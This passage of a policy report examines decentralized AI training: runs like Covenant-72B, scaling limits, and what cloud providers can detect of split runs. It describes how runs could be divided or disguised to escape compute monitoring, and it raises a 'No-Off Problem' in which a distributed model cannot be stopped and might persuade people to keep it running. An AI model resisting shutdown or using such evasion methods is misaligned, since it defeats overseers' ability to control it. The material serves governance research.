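| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70, open to anyone |
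| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 48 chips rented by one company |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 nodes, open to anyone |

In a July 2026 revision of their paper, Sarfi and colleagues still called the 72-billion-parameter run the largest of its kind. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that, after a dispute over the network's governance, the part of Bittensor that had hosted the run announced plans for one with a trillion parameters. In October, Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center surveyed alternatives to concentrated AI and found working systems in almost every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

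### Why reinforcement learning is easier to share

These were all pretraining runs, in which every participant's work has to be merged into the model's parameters at short intervals. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among participants because most of the work is generating many attempts at each problem, and the machines doing this don't need to communicate with each other.

They also send very little data, since an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text. The updated model they receive is much larger. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 8.5 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. Epoch AI explains that the machines can often work with a version two to five updates old, so they can keep generating attempts with the old model while they download the new one.

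Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI had found by the end of that year. To improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, more than 800 nodes generated attempts at training tasks. Prime Intellect discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because identical scores don't show which attempts to encourage. It therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, and the machines generating them used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model. As a result, about 80 percent of the computation could run on machines that took no part in synchronization.

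It is less clear that the training improved INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmark results in which it seems to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether the cause was the decentralized training or wider flaws in how researchers do and evaluate reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that hundreds of machines can share this kind of work, but not that doing so produces a better model.

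Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, at a larger scale but in a centralized setting. Epoch AI takes the model's success as a sign that larger decentralized runs could follow. The choice of centralized training also suggests that the company, despite its commitment to decentralized training, found a single cluster more practical for training a stronger model.

### Why people take part

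Some participants want to earn money, and Covenant AI paid them in tokens. Long, who works at Pluralis, proposes that contributors own shares of the model in proportion to the computing power they provided, and that users pay them for access. He argues that volunteers alone could never supply enough computing power for a frontier model, and that companies will not keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

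Shared ownership works only if nobody can take the whole model and sell access to it more cheaply. Long therefore wants extracting the model to take more computing power than training it from scratch. Dividing the layers helps, since no ordinary participant holds them all. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without ever assembling its full parameters. Pluralis-8B did not fully meet this standard. Pluralis's own servers saved copies of the model during training, so the company presumably had all the layers.

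This goal also conflicts with the common wish for open AI development. Covenant AI published its model under an open license, so anyone can download it and the contributors have no exclusive ownership.

Long uses AI tutors to illustrate the danger of a few companies controlling AI. If most students learned from a handful of models, the companies behind them could shape how a generation understands politics and economics, without disclosing how they trained the models. He argues that smaller countries that could never afford their own model could contribute chips to a shared one and gain a say in its design. Kryś and colleagues agree that wider access could protect people and nations from losing economic and political power. But Covenant-72B's entry cost and Gauntlet's rewards for size suggest that a shared run can still concentrate influence among those with the most chips.

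Private data could give decentralized projects an advantage over large companies. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, security camera recordings and car data, which owners hesitate to hand over to an AI developer. Federated learning would let owners share only model updates. Data could also stay in its country of origin, which might make international projects easier. This benefit remains largely hypothetical for large language models, since Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis's two public models were all trained on public text.

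### Could anyone stop such a run?

A company can stop a training run by switching off its machines, and a government can order it to. Long calls the lack of any similar way to stop a model run by many independent participants the "No-Off Problem", and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach he advocates. The problem applies to using a model as well as training it. If each participant holds some of the model's layers and earns money from its users, the model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online. Stopping it would require nearly all of them to give up their income at about the same time, and new participants could replace those who left. A very capable model might even persuade people to join.

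Long sees one emergency measure, which is for outsiders to join a dangerous run and deliberately send bad updates until it fails. The collapse of Macrocosmos's first open run shows that this can work against a poorly defended system. But every improvement in detecting cheats makes such sabotage harder, whether the project is honest or dangerous. Long thinks that if these checks became nearly perfect, the only option left might be to physically disrupt communications.

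He nevertheless concludes that decentralized training would reduce the overall danger from frontier AI, as does *Position Paper: Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Everyone could inspect the data and methods, so it would be harder to hide a harmful behavior in the model. Developers would have less reason to race each other if they could achieve more by cooperating. Since nobody could extract the model, removing its safeguards would require the consent of the other owners.

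These arguments depend on conditions that the actual projects have not met. Covenant-72B's parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can retrain it for any purpose. The projects also compete with each other, as Cruz's criticism of Covenant-72B shows. Shared control would prevent misuse only if most owners objected to it, and people who earn money from a model have a reason not to object.

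Kryś and colleagues also worry that a network without a center would leave governments with nobody to hold responsible. No project has yet built such a network, and each of the following runs had a central point where a government could have started if it wanted to stop the run. Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could join their pretraining runs. In Pluralis-8B, a single program called the Authorizer admitted every machine. Covenant-72B did not screen participants, but all of its updates went through Cloudflare, and Covenant AI adjusted the training settings during the run. In Gauntlet's original design, one leading validator also published the list of updates for everyone to use.

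Stopping a run permanently is harder. Every participant in Covenant-72B had a complete copy of the model, so a group of them could have moved to another storage service and continued from the last round. Dividing the layers among participants makes a run more fragile, because it can't continue if every copy of one group of layers disappears. But it can resume if someone has saved those layers, and Pluralis has published its software for others to use.

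## How large a model could many small facilities train?

Covenant-72B, the largest model that independent operators have fully trained over the internet, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. Many small facilities could probably train a much larger model, perhaps on the scale of GPT-4, but they are unlikely to catch up with the frontier.

Model size is limited by whether the training method keeps working with larger models and more participants, and by whether somebody can gather enough chips. These are separate problems. Orion-100B's software worked, for example, but Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of the cost.

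### How far can the method stretch?

In December 2025, Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and concluded that slow connections would probably not rule out runs at frontier scale. Ordinary data parallelism, however, would be far too slow over the internet. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, each update of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days, and the full run of roughly 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

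To show how much low-communication methods could help, Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained by sending 8 bits per parameter. Sending 4 bits instead would halve the traffic, and also sending only a quarter of the entries in each update would cut it to an eighth of the original. The same connections could then support training a model eight times as large. By a common rule of thumb, that model should also train on eight times as much text, which would take 64 times the compute. Sending updates while the chips keep working might allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute.

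Together, these steps give a model of 160 billion parameters and a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 30 times the compute used for Covenant-72B but only 3 percent of that used for Grok 4. Epoch AI's optimism about reaching frontier scale therefore depends on further savings, or on participants with much better network connections than INTELLECT-1 had. The review concedes that developers have not tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination, and that some will fail.

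### The cost of thousands of participants

More copies of a model also make training less efficient. From its estimate that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much compute as one, Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as a centralized run. The figure follows if every eightfold increase in copies has the same effect:

compute multiplier = 1.5^(log₈ M)

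M is the number of copies. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.43, the multiplier is 1.5^4.43, or about 6.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure of 1.5. The table also applies the formula to the figures that Google's DiLoCo tests imply: 2.2 for the smallest model and 1.25 for one with 2.4 billion parameters.

| Copies | If eight copies cost 1.25× | If eight copies cost 1.5× | If eight copies cost 2.2× |
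|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6× | 2.3× | 4.8× |
| 512 | 2.0× | 3.4× | 11× |
| 10,000 | 2.7× | 6.0× | 33× |

Large models belong toward the left of the table, so six may be too pessimistic for a frontier model. But applying the formula to 10,000 copies is a guess, since Covenant-72B never merged more than 20 in a round.

Batch size is one reason the cost could rise faster than the formula predicts. According to Lidin and colleagues, each participant in Covenant-72B processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 390,000 tokens. Ten thousand such participants would process 3.9 billion tokens per step. For a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, far larger than any so far, Epoch AI assumed a maximum useful batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, but nobody has shown that it tolerates 3.9 billion tokens. Cruz, whose company sells the competing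 approach of dividing the layers among participants, thinks the returns from adding copies already diminish beyond a couple of dozen.

Dividing the layers among machines reduces the number of copies. If 16 machines shared each copy, as in Orion-100B, 10,000 machines would hold only 625 copies, and the formula would give a multiplier of 3.5. But Orion-100B's chips trained about 65 percent as fast as chips in one place and spent 18 percent of their time synchronizing, so they needed almost twice as much chip time for the same work, which cancels the benefit. Cruz expects to eliminate most of the synchronization time by synchronizing less often, which would help a little.

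### Would internet runs catch up if they kept growing?

Epoch AI's review found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20 times a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown 5 times a year. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(20/5)

Training Consilience took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,700 times as much. The formula gives 5.4 years to close this gap, close to Epoch AI's five and a half, so it would close in 2031. The table repeats the calculation with training runs from 2026.

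| Starting point | Largest internet run | Largest frontier run | Gap | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,700 | 5.4 |
| December 2026, largest known runs | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| December 2026, frontier extrapolated | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10,000 | 6.7 |

The second row probably understates the gap between the internet runs and the largest frontier run. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, more than a year after its release, but developers seldom disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for frontier runs. If that trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest run is now near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the gap has widened to a factor of about 10,000. The trend isn't smooth, however.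 GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The growth rate of 20 times a year is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, so the earliest runs took around 10¹⁸ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 cluster could do that in under a second, and fast growth is easy from such a low base. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record rose eightfold in about 16 months, or just under 5 times a year. At that pace, internet runs would never catch up. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the record has also stood since March. In April, BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-parameter run, which doesn't appear to have produced a model yet.

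A single donor is now supporting a larger training run than the pooled projects have managed. In September 2026 the nonprofit Open Athena began training an open model on computing power donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens with 23 billion active parameters. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

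### Could anyone gather enough chips?

Epoch AI looks for a ceiling by comparing AI training with other large pools of hardware. The first is the volunteer project Folding@home. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so in 100 days it could have done

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and slightly less than the 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for ByteDance's Doubao-pro.

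The real total would be lower, because most of the volunteers' graphics cards could not have held a copy of a large model. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers would sustain their peak for more than three months and that no computation would be wasted. On the other hand, that peak was in 2020, and graphics cards have improved a great deal since. Still, at their peak the volunteers together had only as much computing power as about 6,000 of the 16,384 chips in Meta's Llama 3 cluster.

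The Bitcoin network, in which thousands of operators run machines for profit, is much bigger. The mining company IREN told investors that adding one exahash per second of capacity (a billion billion guesses per second at a cryptographic puzzle) cost $30 million. The whole network had about 943 exahashes per second, or roughly $30 billion of equipment and buildings at that price. Epoch AI calculates that the same money would buy about a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

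This comparison is only about money, because mining machines can't train a language model. IREN's figures for energy use imply that the Bitcoin network draws about 14 gigawatts, so miners have far more electricity than a gigawatt of AI chips would need. Epoch AI puts the cost of the 1.1-gigawatt Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle at $35 billion. At that price per gigawatt, filling 14 gigawatts with AI chips would cost more than $400 billion. Miners also earn bitcoins as soon as their machines do the work, whereas a shared model brings in no money until someone pays to use it.

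Covenant-72B gives a rough idea of how much investors would have to spend. Renting chips for the 24 participants active in an average round would have cost about $2.6 million over the whole run. At the same price per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost nearly $3 billion, not counting any added cost from having more participants.

The third comparison is with AI chips that already exist. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million NVIDIA H100s, the chip Meta used for Llama 3. The largest data center then had less than 2 percent of that total. If owners lent 5 percent of these chips for 100 days, and each chip worked as fast as Meta's did, the chips could perform 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

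| Pool | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 | With a sixfold efficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 0.7% |
| AI chips worth as much as the Bitcoin network | 3 × 10²⁷ | 600% | 100% |
| 5% of the AI chips that existed in 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 540% | 90% |

But few of those chips are available to a pooling project. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI developers don't use much of this computing power, but chips that serve other customers aren't idle. Epoch AI also expects those developers' share to grow. A data center owner with spare hours can usually sell them, and a pooling project would have to offer a better price.

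Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times and that their current rate of growth could last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. At 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8, so the projects would run out of chips well before 2031. If the trend in frontier training compute held, a frontier run in 2031 would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times what AI chips worth as much as the Bitcoin network could do today. AI chips have been getting about 49 percent better for their price each year, which would shrink that gap only about ninefold by then.

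Frontier developers face a similar problem. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, while frontier training runs grow about 5 times a year. These runs therefore take up an increasing share of the world's chips and can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. If their growth slows, the pooled projects will have longer to catch up, but they would be competing with frontier developers for the same chips.

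### One rich developer with many sites

A company that spreads a training run over dozens of its own data centers faces much lower barriers. It can buy identical chips, lay cables and employ engineers at every site, and it needs no system for catching cheats. It also has a stronger motive, because it may have the money for chips but no single site with enough electricity to run them.

To do 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of today's largest run if the trend has held, such a company would need about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At New Carlisle's ratio of 700,000 H100-equivalents to 1.1 gigawatts, they would draw 2.3 gigawatts, or 50 megawatts at each of 45 sites. They would cost about $72 billion. With one copy of the model per site, Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of about 2.1, perhaps less for a model this large. The company could avoid the penalty by paying for links fast enough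 to synchronize the copies at every step.

A developer would still have little reason to use so many sites if it could get the power in one place. Epoch AI reports that the largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, already has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, slightly more than this run requires. Splitting a run becomes attractive when a developer wants several times that many chips, or wants them running sooner than a utility can supply the power. Developers can also do more with the same chips by training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If developers stop lengthening their runs, they will need more chips at once and may spread training over more clusters to get them.

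*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes a similar distinction between the two cases. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that slow and unreliable connections make it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, a more pessimistic view than Epoch AI's later review. Training across several small data centers seemed more plausible. The article quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. But it reports that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all their locations together. Smaller buildings don't make the chips cheaper, so training across several sites is open to much the same companies that could build a giant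 campus.

### Does it matter if the model trails?

Pooled projects will probably also lag further behind in quality than the difference in compute suggests. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. Since early 2026, the models' error at predicting this code has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. A pooled project with the same compute couldn't count on repeating whatever OpenAI did to achieve this.

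A model well behind the frontier may still be very capable, because the compute needed for any given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI finds that it falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it falls tenfold a year, a pool the size of Folding@home could match Grok 4 in the autumn of 2027, about two years after that model's release, even with a sixfold penalty. If it falls threefold a year, the pool could not do so until early 2030. Epoch AI warns that changing some of its assumptions could shift its estimates by almost a factor of ten. The calculation also assumes that pooled projects could use the improved methods and data, some of which companies keep secret.

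A dangerous ability stays dangerous after the leading models become more capable, so what a pool can train matters more for safety than how far it trails the frontier. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to trail the frontier by less than their lack of chips would suggest, and thinks they could lead to larger open models if they keep publishing their models' parameters.

For now, anyone who wants a capable open model can get a better one than pools of small facilities have trained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose parameters are free to download, took about 20 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. A pool could matter more if companies stopped releasing such models, or if it started from one and improved it with reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect tried to do with INTELLECT-2. Starting from a released model would spare the pool the part of training that takes the most compute. Erdil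 cautions that researchers don't yet understand reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so it is hard to predict how much a pool could improve a model this way.

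## What can one compute provider see of a run it hosts in part?

A cloud company can easily notice that a customer is renting thousands of AI chips, and it can often tell that the customer is training a model. It usually can't tell whether it is hosting the whole training run or only part of it. A landlord who supplies only a building and electricity sees less. When a developer trains in its own data centers, no outside provider sees the run.

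### What cloud companies record

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers to find out what they record about customers. Providers record most of this data for ordinary business reasons, such as billing and maintenance.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
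|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, bank details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Rental | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Machine | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not apply |

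Cloud companies also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, and some charge for it.

The rental records are the most reliable because the customer's bill depends on them. Heim and Egan (2023) pointed out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that these records show how much computing each customer uses, and therefore roughly how large its AI project could be. Identity records are weaker, since a customer can give false details or rent through another company. To address this problem, banks investigate who ultimately controls a high-risk customer. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

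Cloud companies normally don't look at a customer's code or data unless the customer permits it, the law compels it or the system needs repair. They therefore don't know how many parameters a model has, how much text the customer is training it on, or whether training began with random parameters or with a partly trained model from elsewhere. A company's records also cover only its own services, not the customer's accounts with competitors.

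Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install all the software. The cloud company still controls the network, but it cannot easily measure how busy the chips are. It therefore does not always have machine records for a large customer.

### A run divided among four companies

Suppose that a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly among four cloud companies. Each one hosts 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer rents NVIDIA H100 chips that achieve 400 trillion operations per second, as Meta's did for Llama 3, and trains for 100 days, it needs this many at each company:

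2.5 × 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 7,200 chips

This comes to about 17.4 million chip-hours per company. Cruz's 2026 figure of about $50 an hour for eight newer B200 chips gives a rough idea of the price. One B200 can do the work of about 2.3 H100s, so each company would receive about $48 million, and the whole run would cost about $190 million. A customer of this size might well negotiate a discount.

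Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly twice as much chip time. By that estimate, each company would host about 15,000 chips.

Either way, each company would notice that it had a very large customer, though that customer would not be unique. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 chips. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to stand out because it used tens of thousands of chips, but a quarter of this run would use fewer than that.

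A provider may notice a large customer without recognizing that the customer is training one large model. The customer could be using the same chips to serve a finished model to the public or to train several small models. Knowing the size of the whole run is harder still, because the provider would have to know what the customer is doing elsewhere.

Each company can still use its rental records to calculate the most computation its chips could have performed. An H100 can theoretically perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so 7,200 of them could perform at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Measurements of how busy the chips were would bring the estimate closer to the true 2.5 × 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues describe such a figure as an upper bound on any single workload. That is correct for work on the company's own machines but not for the whole training run, which in this example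 exceeds even the theoretical maximum.

The developer could also use the four companies one after another, moving the partly trained model to the next company each time. The table compares the two arrangements for a model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on about 17 trillion tokens. It assumes that the simultaneous copies exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, with each company's chips processing 4 million tokens per step.

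| What each company hosts | All four at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7,200 | 28,900 |
| Duration | 100 days | 25 days |
| Computation | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training data exchanged with other sites | 0.5 terabytes each way, every 14 minutes | About 6 terabytes at each handover |

Heim and colleagues recommend that companies estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because a high rate can reveal a run that moves from one provider to another. A cluster of 28,900 chips could complete the whole run in 100 days, so a company might ask why the customer was leaving after 25 days. The rate is much less helpful when all four companies host the run at once, because each one sees only a quarter of the computation.

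### What the network traffic would show

The best clue to a simultaneous run is the data entering and leaving the cluster. In the example, each company's chips would send about 5,200 terabytes of updates in 100 days and receive a similar amount. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that this traffic would be conspicuous, because an ordinary training run needs to exchange little data with the outside world. The exchanges would also come at regular intervals.

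A provider could not identify synchronization from the volume of traffic alone. A customer that saved a full backup of this model to another site every hour would send about 14,000 terabytes in the same period. But backups travel mostly in one direction, while synchronization sends similar amounts both ways. A provider that found heavy traffic in both directions would have good reason to suspect that its customer was also using someone else's chips for training.

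But few companies would have a commercial reason to look, and they could not tell from the pattern how large the run was. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring the internet addresses a cluster communicates with, as well as the volume of data. But an address might belong to a storage service rather than to another group of chips. The participants in Covenant-72B, for example, exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, so each participant's provider would have seen traffic to Cloudflare, not to the other participants. Even if a company identified one other site, it would not know how many chips were there or whether more sites were involved.

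A developer that rents four clusters from the same company is much easier to detect, because the company can add up the rental records and see both ends of the traffic between them. Heim and colleagues call this case relatively straightforward, provided the company knows the accounts belong to the same customer.

### Can a provider recognize training?

Seferis and Fist propose a simple test that uses mainly data that companies already have. A company checks whether the total computation, the computation per second and the bandwidth between machines each exceed a fixed threshold. It labels the work "training" if all three do, "potentially training" if only one or two do, and "non-training" if none does. Customers can also declare that they are training.

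For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the test's threshold for total computation at 10²⁴, so that it also catches parts of larger runs. Each part in the example is 25 times that threshold and would count at least as "potentially training". The test is cautious because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection.

The drawback of this caution is that the test measures whether a customer has the resources to train a large model, not whether it is doing so. A company that serves a popular model from an equally large and well-connected cluster could get the same label. To tell training from serving, the provider needs to examine how the chips behave.

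Training and inference (using a finished model) both run a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass and a parameter update. Large training runs also keep their chips steadily busy, while the load from inference varies with user demand. Heim and colleagues cite research from 2022 that used such differences to identify AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a cloud company would encounter. They add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

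Newer studies have reached higher accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that NVIDIA chips routinely provide, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once per second. They collected data from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the customer's code or data. Some earlier methods collected more detailed measurements but slowed the work by a factor of at least 13.

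The classifier recognized 98.9 percent of training but also mistook 3.1 percent of other work for training. If a cloud company had 1,000 large jobs and 20 of them were training, it would correctly flag about 20 jobs and wrongly flag about 30 at those rates. The rates apply to 30-second samples, so a company that watched each job for days could average out random mistakes, but not mistakes that the classifier made consistently about one kind of work.

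Accuracy also fell when customers disguised their training. The hardest disguises were designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier, and their detection rate was 43 to 87 percent when the classifier had not seen that disguise before. Training on several chips was easier to recognize, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 percent. That is encouraging for large runs, but no machine in the study had more than eight chips, while each part of the example has 7,200.

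Rahman and Tajdari's measurements come from software on the rented machine, which a bare-metal customer controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip. They made five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, during which the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws current in a distinctive pattern.

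Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a system with the same type of chip and a small model. The system learns what the customer's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. When the declared work was inference or idling, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the samples that contained training. In one test that mixed training with inference, it found all 188 periods of training, typically within three seconds.

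This approach needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work. If the customer trains a model during the recording, the system may later treat training as normal. The system also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A company monitoring 7,200 chips separately at that rate would get more than 800 false alarms per hour, so it would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting.

These studies suggest that a cloud company with the right measurements could usually recognize the training in each quarter of the example, at least if the developer didn't disguise it. Splitting the run doesn't remove the signs of training, because between synchronizations each site processes batches and updates its copy of the model as it would in a complete run. For the same reason, a quarter of a large run looks much like the whole of a smaller one. Even if the company could detect training perfectly,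 it would have only its own 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to report.

Nobody has shown that these classifiers work on a frontier run. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each tested a single chip. Seferis and Fist note that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training, so outsiders have little to test a classifier on. Cloud companies are better placed to test one because they have records of their largest customers' workloads.

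### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, although it is part of training. The chips that do it don't perform backward passes or update any parameters.

In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts did about 80 percent of the computation. If a developer rented those machines from one cloud company and the machines that updated the model from another, the first company would host most of the computation but see only inference. Its classifier could correctly label the work as inference without showing that it was part of a training run.

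The company might notice that new versions of the model kept arriving. A model in the middle of reinforcement learning usually receives new versions more often than one serving ordinary users. The company would have to connect these deliveries with the inference to realize that the customer was training the model with reinforcement learning.

If the same chips both generate attempts and update the model during reinforcement learning, a classifier that examines a few seconds at a time could call the work inference at one moment and training the next. Its accuracy on such work is uncertain. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings are all of fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with additional examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training tasks doesn't include reinforcement learning.

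As developers spend more computing power on models that reason at length before answering, it may get harder to decide how much of a customer's computing to count as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, partly because extra computation during inference can also make a model more capable. A cloud company could still measure how much computing its customer used in total.

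### Landlords and developers with their own sites

Some operators rent chips from a cloud company, some rent a building with a power supply and install their own machines, and others own everything.

| Who provides the site | Noticing a large customer | Recognizing training | Knowing the size of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Yes, from rental records | Often, with suitable measurements | Only if it hosts the whole run and knows that it does |
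| Landlord | Yes, but the tenant may not be the developer | Perhaps, with a fast power meter | No |
| The developer itself | No outside customer | The developer knows | The developer knows |

A landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity the building uses. A group of 7,200 H100s would need about 11 megawatts at the ratio of chips to power at the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle. But the tenant might be a cloud company with many customers, and then the landlord would not know which developer was using the chips. The landlord also has no access to the tenant's machines, so it cannot collect the measurements that Rahman and Tajdari used.

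A provider might be able to recognize training from a building's power use. During each training step, chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients. When thousands of chips do this together, the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that finds this rhythm even when it gradually speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1 percent of buildings without a large run.

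The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. A landlord needs only the total energy use to bill a tenant, so the landlord would probably have to install a faster meter. The result also comes from simulated buildings. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements but had no measurements to check their model of inference against.

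Kimpson and colleagues' method looks for steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Steps in large runs can take longer, about 8 seconds in the four-company example. Searching for slower rhythms might detect them, but they didn't test this. They also point out that some other work has a similar rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model. A provider that detected the rhythm would therefore have reason to ask questions, but wouldn't have proof of training.

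Electricity use is an even weaker indicator of the amount of computation, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and on how the chip runs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter could miss on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. An inspector with much more information and control, including the ability to repeat the declared work, could reduce this to about 6 percent, but a landlord would ordinarily have no right to that access.

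A developer that trains in its own data centers may have better records than any cloud company, but all of those records belong to the developer. Google split its Gemini 1.0 Ultra run between sites and could still count every chip and every hour. No outside cloud company was in a position to notice the run, nor would one have been if Google had trained the model in one building.

Buying chips from another company doesn't fill this gap. Heim and Egan explain that a seller of ordinary chips can't monitor their use after the sale, while a cloud company can observe its customers continuously and cut off their access. Google also designs its own chips, so it doesn't depend on an outside designer that would at least know how many it had.

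Heim and colleagues want the rules for cloud companies to also cover developers that supply their own computing, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. A developer that reports on itself has a conflict of interest, so they suggest that regulators may need to inspect these developers' sites directly or protect employees who report violations.

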